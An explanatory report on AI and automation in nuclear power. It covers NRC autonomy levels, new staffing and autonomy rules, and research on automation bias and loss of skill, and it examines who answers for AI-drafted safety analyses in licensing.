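A protection system and an AI controller may both act without approval, but they differ in where their behaviour comes from. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023 as NUREG-2261, uses the word *automation* only for systems that follow predefined rules, and gives reactor protection as its example. In an *autonomous* system, an algorithm's training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. Engineers chose the protection system's limit and can explain it. Tracing and tracking are both harder to show for the trained system because nobody chose its response in the same way.

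The plan sets out five provisional levels:

- Level 0: no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps people with work that would not affect safety, security or control of the plant.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: AI decides and acts, with human oversight.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates the plant and adapts, without relying on people to intervene or oversee it.

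A human is in the loop at level 2, on the loop at level 3, and out of the loop at level 4. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny. That seems right as a starting point, but neither the levels nor the loop terms specify how much time the person has to act.

Regulators have so far produced more principles than rules. The NRC's record of its AI work lists a paper with the Canadian and UK regulators on 5 September 2024 on guiding principles for safe and secure use of AI in nuclear applications, followed in October by an assessment of gaps in the NRC's own rules. The IAEA added guidance in 2025, but none of these documents binds a licensee. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who leads work on the AI plan, called the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements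 for AI* (2025), though the agency was considering more specific requirements.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, if AI runs the plant, guidance on control rooms might shift from keeping them habitable, with clean air and low radiation, towards protecting equipment. A control room designed that way would be poorly suited to people who had to take over when the AI failed.

Research on AI that moves control rods is at an early stage. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 360 million parameters to write control-rod commands that would bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. They ran each command in a physics simulator and judged it by how close the final power came to the target. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples,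 and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, it no longer missed by more than 10% in the scenarios they sampled.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on a balanced mix of four types of rod movement, but it moved a single group of rods in 95% of runs. They regard this as a preference for the more robust strategy, and they may well be right. No engineer specified the preference, so it also shows what the NRC's definition of autonomy means in practice.

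They tested a single adjustment in simulation, under normal conditions. They did not test abnormal operation or faulty sensors, and they propose the model only as one component inside a system that verifies and monitors it. Those limits matter a great deal because Three Mile Island was an abnormal event with a misleading indicator, and tests using only accurate readings provide no evidence of how the controller would have performed there. The 92% is also far below what a control system needs by itself, although a separate verification step could reject some of the other 8% before anything moved.

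### New rules on staffing, remote operation and autonomy

Three sets of US rules bear on how much an operator's job can be reduced. Part 53, a licensing route open to all reactor types, has been in effect since 29 April 2026, according to slides published by the American Nuclear Society. The other two are still proposals.

Part 53 drops the fixed staffing table and divides plants by whether they rely on operators to limit the consequences of an accident. If a plant does, the applicant must show through human factors analysis that it has proposed enough licensed operators. If it doesn't, the plant can use "generally licensed" operators, whom the company trains and examines under an NRC-approved programme. According to eCFR, enough of these operators must still be on duty to monitor the reactors continually, and they must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are, which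 under this wording need not be a control room beside the reactor.

Part 53 gives machines a larger role in *load following*, which means adjusting a plant's output to match demand on the grid. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with cautious limits must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. But emergency departures from the licence still need a person's approval beforehand, even at plants that can withstand an accident without operators.

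The NRC's proposed overhaul of July 2026 could indirectly affect function allocation, though most of it concerns other matters. It would let licensees use risk calculations to show that a change to the plant doesn't need prior NRC approval, and a control system upgrade that moves work from people to machines might qualify. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 measures on matters such as construction, siting and licence renewal. They span eight parts of the regulations, not including Part 55, which covers operators' licences. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

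The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a separate proposal for microreactors and others with similarly low risk, would let applicants include design features and programmes for running a reactor remotely or autonomously. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor qualifies if it holds no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and keeps the dose at the site boundary to 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in an accident. A reactor that can stay within that dose without any operator action counts as "operator-independent" and may use generally licensed operators. The NRC asked the public whether to allow remote and autonomous operation at all, and with what safeguards. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* lists the assumptions behind such operation among the points that will decide whether the rule works.

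Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet under Part 57, which makes NUREG-0711's advice to add up all of a person's duties important. Suppose one operator watches ten microreactors and a storm disturbs all ten at once. If each needs 5 minutes of attention, the last one waits 45 minutes. If that reactor is operator-independent, the public would be safe during the wait. But that description comes from a safety analysis, and if the analysis is wrong, the operator may be looking at another reactor when the error becomes apparent.

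### What "less than 5% intervention" could mean

At steady power, ordinary automatic controllers already regulate much of a reactor's pressure, water level and flow, while the crew mostly monitors, tests equipment and makes occasional changes. The 5% on the Department of Energy's slide could therefore be a modest target or a drastic one, depending on how the work is measured. In a hypothetical 12-hour shift, controllers make one adjustment every ten seconds, or 4,320 in all. The crew spends 90 minutes making 40 adjustments by hand and makes all 20 operating decisions, such as when to test a pump.

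| What the percentage counts | This shift | What 5% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | 40 of 4,360, or 0.9% | The plant is already there |
| Working time | 90 of 720 minutes, or 12.5% | 36 minutes of hands-on work per shift |
| Decisions | 20 of 20, or 100% | The crew makes one decision and machines make 19 |

The slide describes plants much as they are if we use the first count, but a plant at level 3 or above on the NRC's scale if we use the last.

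Under the middle reading, operators may get too little practice. An operator who works the minimum of five 12-hour shifts a quarter is on shift for 60 hours, and 5% of that is 3 hours of hands-on control. Simulator training can replace some of the lost practice, and crews already have to rely on it for rare accidents. Still, a designer who cuts routine work should show that crews can take over as quickly as the safety analysis assumes, and should test this again after the crews have spent a year or two mostly watching.

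The slide's figure leaves out emergencies. A plant could reach 5% by automating routine adjustments while improving its displays and keeping a well-drilled crew, which might make emergencies easier to handle. Or it could reach 5% by employing fewer people and moving them off site. To tell which approach a plant had taken, a regulator would need to see the function allocation behind the percentage, including who is supposed to notice when the automation fails and how many minutes they would have.

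## How well people catch the errors of reliable automation

Designers usually leave the job of noticing when automation fails to the people whose work they automated. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this job is difficult. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. By the time operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Yet after years of watching a machine, they have had less practice than people who ran the plant by hand.

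The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in at once must decide with much less information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can replace this watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better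 decisions than they do, since they have little basis for judging whether a particular decision is right.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

*Complacency* is the tendency to check automation less closely because it has worked well. Even diligent people can become complacent. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 AI-drafted calculations a week, spends half an hour on each, and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. On average, she will see one such error every 50 weeks, after 500 hours of checking. She gets almost no practice at recognising these errors, and skipping a check would do no harm 999 times out of 1,000.

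A more reliable tool can still be safer overall, since what matters in the end is how many errors get past both the tool and the person:

errors that get through = tool's error rate × share the person misses

If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 40% of its errors, 2% of the results are still wrong after review. If a better version is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer, now less watchful, misses 80% of its errors, the figure falls to 0.8%, so the plant is better off. But an analyst who assumed the reviewer would still miss 40% would have predicted 0.4%, half the real figure. Safety analysts often multiply failure rates like this, and the result is too optimistic if improving the first safeguard weakens the second.

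### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. In a simple flight simulation, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not completely reliable. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce 6 events and gave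 a wrong instruction for 6.

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Despite these errors, they did better overall than students without it.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
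| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows by subtraction. These students had no computer instructions to mislead them.)

The aid was an improvement if all 100 events matter equally, because it added five correct responses. But if the 88 were routine and the other 12 could each have caused a crash, it reduced the number of dangerous events that the students handled correctly from nearly 12 to fewer than 6.

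The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought its instructions were about 82% reliable, when the actual figure was 94%, so too much trust in the computer does not explain their errors well. A label warning users that "AI can make mistakes" would not have given these students new information, because they already knew the aid could be wrong.

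A better explanation is that they didn't look. In three further studies, Skitka gave students written scenarios that stated what the computer reported, what the gauges showed and how reliable each was. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.04, practically no preference. The students did lean towards shutting the reactor down, whichever source indicated overheating, and more strongly if a mistake could release radioactivity. But the bias towards the computer disappeared when nobody had to look for the contrary evidence. Later laboratory work suggests that failing to look is only part of the explanation, since some people do look at a contradictory reading and then discount it or fail to take it in.

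Professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights (*Automation Bias*, 1998). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one of the events, a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough by itself and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also report that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An assessor who asks reviewers how they check a machine's output may therefore get an honest but inaccurate answer.

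### Clinicians and AI advice

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments on this question. One of the most useful, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, is summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

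Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI predictions, to set a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a sound model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

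| | Sound advice | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| With explanations | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes in diagnostic accuracy from the baseline. Without explanations, bad advice did almost four times as much harm as good advice did good. If a share *p* of the advice is biased, the average change in accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*

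This reaches zero when *p* = 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%, and below that level the tool helps on average. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool that gave bad advice about one patient in five, so on this evidence most tools a hospital would consider should improve average accuracy.

Suppose 5% of the advice is biased and the hospital sees 10,000 such patients. Sound advice for 9,500 of them adds about 276 correct diagnoses, and biased advice for the other 500 loses about 57. The net gain of about 219 might well be worth having, although the 57 losses could fall mainly on the very old.

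Gains and losses don't cancel out like this in a reactor. If AI helps engineers get 276 more pipe calculations right but leads them to get one temperature limit wrong, the correct calculations won't keep the fuel from overheating. A nuclear reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the dangerous errors people catch. Average accuracy can rise while that share falls, as it did for Skitka's students.

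Trials with large language models (LLMs) have found much the same pattern. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports a randomised trial published in 2025 in which GPT-4 helped clinicians assess patients with chest pain. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. This is a large benefit, but the trial was not designed to plant errors and see who caught them.

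In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and then asked them to diagnose six cases. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest. Since every participant had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them. OpenAI has since replaced the models used in both trials. Newer models may make fewer errors, but that could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

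### Experts, and whether the person adds anything

Experts catch more of automation's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers classified 20% correctly and the very experienced readers 46%.

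*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people working alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

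These findings give some support to the case for having fewer people in the loop. Where software is more accurate than its reviewers and they can't tell when it is wrong, letting them overrule it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the findings are again averages, mostly over tasks where one error is no worse than another, and they don't measure how well a person catches a rare failure with grave consequences. They also suggest that a reviewer is worth having when they know something the software doesn't. At a plant, that could be how a particular valve behaves in winter, or which assumption an earlier inspection found to be false.

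### Loss of skill

Reviewers can only use such knowledge if they retain it. Complacent people may recover quickly once something alarms them, but lost skill takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge worried that operators monitoring automated plants in 1983 were relying on skills they had learned from manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

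Direct measurements are scarce, partly because researchers need to test people with the automation switched off. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on a study by NASA research psychologist Stephen Casner, which found that pilots who rely too much on cockpit automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Their hand-flying held up better than mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A pilot could therefore pass a test of hand-flying and still be unready to take over. The crew of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected.

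The most striking recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to point out possible growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors missed adenomas they would have found before the AI was introduced. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

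However, the study was observational. The centres did not assign doctors at random to work with AI, and something else may have changed in the same months, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have lost the habit of searching more than the ability. If so, practice without AI should restore the habit fairly soon. A nuclear licensee would see similar effects from either loss when the AI tool was unavailable, but would need a different remedy for each.

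### Accountability, second checkers and training

Making people accountable has had mixed results as a remedy. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they told some of their pilots that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by going back through the data, and conscientiousness might explain both the feeling and the checking. The effect was clearer in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

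This is another reason to tick named responsibility last on the checklist. Making people answer for whether they got the decision right may encourage them to check, but there is less reason to expect that from a signature that only confirms they followed the procedure.

In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would act as a safeguard, using 144 students in the same flight simulation. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The experimenters also varied the training, and added the word "Verify" to every computer instruction for half the participants.

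| Measure | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No effect | No effect |
| "Verify" on the screen | No effect | No effect |
| Telling people they must verify | No effect | No significant effect (3.31 of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training) |
| Teaching people about automation bias | No effect | Fewer (2.59 of 6) |

Even with the best of these, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals, which is the most troubling result for organisations that rely on several signatures. On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

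Second checks may still be useful. The experiment did not test independent verification, in which a qualified person who did not produce the work forms a judgement separately. The students in each pair shared a screen and a misleading aid, and the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result is a reason to insist that the second check be separate, because two people who start from the same computer output may share its mistake.

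Stein reports that aviation training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that it helps particularly when people experience deliberate automation failures instead of only being told that failures can happen. This fits laboratory findings that a failure changes how people use an aid more than a run of successes does. However, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue in a review that training and new procedures don't address all the causes of the problem. Calling it "over-reliance" can obscure this by suggesting that people only need to be told to rely less.

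### Explanations and other design measures

Results so far have disappointed the many people who hoped that explanations would make AI systems safe to use by helping people spot faulty reasoning. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model's explanations often highlighted irrelevant areas, which might have warned a careful reader. But accuracy with biased advice was only about two percentage points higher with explanations than without, a difference that could be due to chance. If the study's point estimates were exact, the break-even share of biased advice would rise from 20% to 33% (4.4 / 13.5), but the data aren't precise enough to support that claim.

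A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. Better explanations may yet help. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation tools. But all of these explanations were highlighted images, whereas an LLM explains itself in fluent prose. We can't tell from these studies whether engineers would find errors more easily in prose explanations or simply find them more convincing.

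Changing when and how people see the machine's answer looks more promising. Skitka's scenario studies suggest that it would help to put contrary evidence beside the recommendation, so that nobody has to search for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think first, for instance by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that adopts this approach should expect complaints and watch for staff who enter any answer just to see the AI's.

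Bainbridge's suggestions were about the machinery and still sound sensible, though she supported them with arguments rather than trials. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Operators should also control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical.

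### From minutes to months

Most of this evidence comes from decisions that take seconds or minutes, whereas a nuclear safety review can last months. The extra time should help, because a reviewer can find the original data, repeat a calculation and ask a colleague, which a pilot with a fire warning cannot do. Stein accepts this but argues that slow work has its own risks. Over months or years, reviewers may come to believe that a document has no problems if an AI tool flags none, and each may assume that somebody else has checked. He says direct evidence about AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because the practice is new. These risks are therefore reasonable predictions from other fields, but their size is not yet known.

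An organisation can estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss by planting realistic ones in AI-drafted pages. If it plants 20 among several hundred pages and the reviewers catch 12, their estimated miss rate is roughly 40%. Stein recommends periodic blind tests, and the organisation should repeat the exercise after a year or two because complacency and loss of skill would not show up in the first month. Twenty errors are too few for a precise figure, and reviewers who know a test is under way will probably check more carefully than usual. Even a rough figure would be better than assuming that a qualified reviewer with enough time catches everything.

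## Who answers for a nuclear safety analysis, and how AI now drafts it

A reactor licence application can run to thousands of pages, but most of the work comes before the writing. Engineers must first decide what could go wrong, which accidents the plant must survive and how much margin is enough. People keep far more control when an AI tool writes up those decisions than when it makes them.

### One hazard, from first list to final document

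The example here is a loss of cooling in a reactor with one main cooling pump and two backups. The plant and its numbers are invented, but the analysis follows the usual steps.

**Identify the hazards.** Engineers go through the plant part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. For example, the main pump could stop, a pipe could break, or debris could block the water intake. They also consider outside causes such as floods, and look at what has gone wrong at similar plants. A hazard missed at this stage is hard to catch later, because the later steps only deal with the hazards identified here.

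They then sort the events by how often each is likely to start. The NRC has proposed fixed thresholds for this, which its independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). An event expected at least once in 10,000 years of running a reactor would be a *design-basis event*, and one expected less often than that but at least once in a million years would be *beyond design basis*. Applicants could generally leave out anything rarer.

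The thresholds apply to the upper end of the uncertainty range, not to the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate for a pipe break is once in 20,000 years, but the data are limited and the upper bound is once in 5,000. The break counts as a design-basis event and needs the stricter analysis. An author who used the best estimate would put it in the wrong category, and the finished text might still look normal.

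Engineers analyse the **design-basis accidents**. Guerra and Khlaaf, the two critics of the Vienna presentation, describe these in a report for the AI Now Institute as accidents the plant has to withstand without harm to people or the environment. The engineers make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For the pump failure, they might assume that the reactor is running slightly above full power and that one backup is broken. If the metal around the fuel peaks at 1,050 °C in their simulation, and the limit is 1,200 °C, the margin is 150 °C.

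**Estimate the probabilities.** Suppose the main pump stops once in 10 years and each backup fails to start 1 time in 100. If the backups fail independently, the reactor loses all three pumps this often:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years

But if both backups get their power from one switchboard, which fails 1 time in 1,000, the answer changes:

0.1 × (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00011 per year, or once in about 9,000 years

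The shared switchboard makes the accident 11 times as likely. Someone who multiplied the pump figures correctly but didn't know how the plant was wired would miss this.

A full *probabilistic risk assessment* covers damage to the reactor core, the release of radioactivity, and the resulting illness and deaths. Guerra and Khlaaf trace this method to WASH-1400, a 1975 US study. Regulators kept the method, but in 1979 the NRC moved away from the study itself because of technical gaps, including uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment.

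Engineers also **examine severe accidents**, asking what happens if the safeguards fail. For events beyond the design basis, the NRC's draft guidance calls for realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, and lets engineers count on ordinary equipment if the event would leave it working. They also look for *cliff edges*, where slightly worse conditions have much worse consequences. For example, if a wall protects both backup pumps from floods of up to 5 metres, a 5.1-metre flood may disable them.

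**Choose protective measures.** Giving one backup its own power supply would return the expected frequency of losing all three pumps to about once in 100,000 years. In Britain, the licensee must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, so it would have to add the supply unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The NRC applies a related principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), to radiation doses, and has proposed a rule on it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Since the new power supply can itself fail or catch fire, the engineers add it to the list of hazards and repeat the analysis.

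The engineers then write the demonstration, in which they argue that the fuel stays below its limit because either backup can cool it and the two don't share a power supply. They cite the simulation and the pump tests as evidence. They also set conditions that keep the argument true, such as testing the backups every month and shutting down the reactor if one is out of service for more than three days.

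### The licensee, the signatory and the checker

The licensee answers for all this work, whoever does it. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* place the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility. The licensee can't delegate that responsibility.

British rules go further by requiring the licensee to understand the analysis. Principle FP.4 of the UK regulator's safety assessment principles requires it to demonstrate, through a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment, that it understands the hazards and their control. A standard licence condition also requires "suitably qualified and experienced persons", or SQEPs, for any duty that may affect the safety of operations. Competence depends on the task, so an expert on pumps may not be suitable for analysing earthquakes. Since the condition applies to persons, a licensee that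 uses AI would still need somebody who knows the subject as well as how to use the tool.

American law also requires the applicant, or an officer authorised to act for it, to sign the licence application under oath or affirmation. Section 50.9 of the federal nuclear regulations requires the information that applicants and licensees give the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects, with no exception for mistakes made by software.

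No officer can personally check thousands of pages, so the one who signs has to rely on the engineers who signed the separate parts. If one of those engineers only skimmed an AI draft, the officer is swearing to something nobody at the company has properly checked. Another rule, section 50.5, prohibits individuals, including employees of contractors and suppliers, from deliberately submitting information they know is inaccurate. An engineer who honestly overlooks an AI tool's mistake would not break that rule, but the company could still breach section 50.9.

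The duty to check comes from Appendix B, a set of quality assurance rules from 1970. Its Criterion III, which also covers accident analysis, requires companies to verify designs, for instance through a design review, a different calculation method or a test. The verifier can work for the same company as the designer but must be a different person.

AI makes this rule harder to apply. If a program writes the pump analysis and one engineer checks it, the company might claim to meet the requirement by counting the program as the designer and the engineer as the verifier. But then nobody has done the original reasoning, and only one person has looked at the result. It would be safer to treat the engineer who adopts the draft as its author and have a second engineer verify it. This would also preserve the rule's purpose of having two people think about the problem.

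### What changed in 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) proposed overhaul of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, seems to leave the personal duties unchanged, since its summary lists neither the oath nor section 50.9 among the major changes. But the proposal would reduce some of the NRC's own checking.

Only applicants building a copy of an earlier plant, with no change to its safety equipment, could choose Appendix T, a shorter set of quality rules, instead of Appendix B. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found the new rules adequate and suggested that the NRC might reconsider the restriction to repeat plants. NRC staff told the committee that Appendix T supports all the attributes of quality in Appendix B, which presumably include a separate design check. But Appendix T may end NRC oversight of suppliers. In that case,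 the licensee's own check would matter more if a supplier used AI to draft an analysis.

Licensees could also change some of their methods of analysis without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable programme for showing their models are credible. The programme has to establish that the software solves its equations correctly and that the equations match reality. It also has to establish how uncertain the results are. If the owner of the imaginary reactor switched to a new model that put the peak temperature at 980 °C instead of 1,050 °C, the programme would have to establish whether the extra 70 degrees of margin was real.

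A schedule that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) published in May gives 29 December 2026 as the date for the final rule.

Another rule, already final, lets commercial applicants reuse analysis and test data from reactor demonstrations run by DOE and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In some of the nearly 140 comments, commenters worried that the rule would lower safety standards or weaken independent review. The NRC added a subsection confirming that the standards stay the same, and said it would still do its own reviews. The rule creates an obvious use for software that can turn DOE safety documents into NRC ones.

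### Four uses of AI

People often use the term "AI licensing tools" for tools that do different jobs. The table separates four uses, with the cooling pumps as the example.

| Use | What the tool does | A mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Finds reports of similar pumps failing | Misses the one report that mentions a shared switchboard |
| Converting an analysis | Moves the finished pump analysis into the layout the NRC requires | Puts a correct number under the wrong heading |
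| Drafting new text | Writes the argument that the backups are sufficient | Gives a plausible reason that the engineers never established |
| Performing analysis | Chooses which failures to simulate, runs the simulations and judges the margin | Leaves out a failure that nobody else then considers |

**Searching records** is the most common use. Nearly all US reactors were offered the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), from the Californian company Atomic Canyon, this year. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part of NIVA answers questions from regulatory guides and industry standards, and another finds records of past events at nuclear plants. Its search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Atomic Canyon (2026) says that the answers cite the source records, so users can look them up.

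Users have good reason to do so. When Robert Austin of EPRI, a research organisation that helped develop NIVA, presented the pilot project to the NRC in March, his slides warned that all the screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT" (Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*). People can use citations to check what the tool found, but not to discover a report it missed.

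Atomic Canyon also supplies Neutron, which searches a plant's own records. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California hopes it will cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. Nuclearn, a competitor, says it has more than 65 US partners. One is the reactor developer NuScale (2026), which says an initial trial showed the technology could cut search time by up to 80%. These are companies' claims about their own products or projects, and a faster search isn't necessarily more complete.

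*IEEE Spectrum*'s October report, quoted on Slashdot, stresses that people supervise both companies' language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". NIVA may move a little closer to operations, because Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting module that will guide staff through technical questions. A pilot is planned for later this year.

**Drafting new text** is the use that Microsoft has promoted most. Earlier this year, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft deployed a tool to show that AI models can generate engineering and safety analysis reports for construction permits and operating licences. The U.S. Department of Energy also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which estimated that AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review time by as much as 50%. No licensing project has yet demonstrated these savings.

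Guerra and Khlaaf list the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse among the companies promoting AI for licensing documents. Westinghouse (2025) says in a sponsored article that an assistant called bertha and a system called HiVE power all its AI applications. Guerra and Khlaaf also mention a project by Lloyd's Register and Microsoft to draft permit documents for nuclear-powered shipping using historical licensing data.

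Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI daily, and his team drafts regulatory and safety documents with it. He told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI can get you "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert has to examine the result and "ultimately, you are responsible". The saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because the tool doesn't mark which 10 to 30% is missing or wrong, so the expert still has to read everything.

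Using AI for **performing analysis** is much less developed. The nearest example is a project by the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel, which has a $906,382 DOE grant. An LLM will link existing computer models, pass data between them and catch common errors. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the project, told Cowboy State Daily that the LLM won't invent new physics or make decisions by itself.

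This keeps the scientific methods under human control, but the LLM could still introduce errors when passing data between programs. Old fuel conducts heat less well than fresh fuel, so if the LLM gave a simulation the conductivity of fresh fuel for a reactor containing old fuel, the simulation would calculate the wrong temperature even if its physics were sound. The engineers would need a record of what the LLM had passed to each program.

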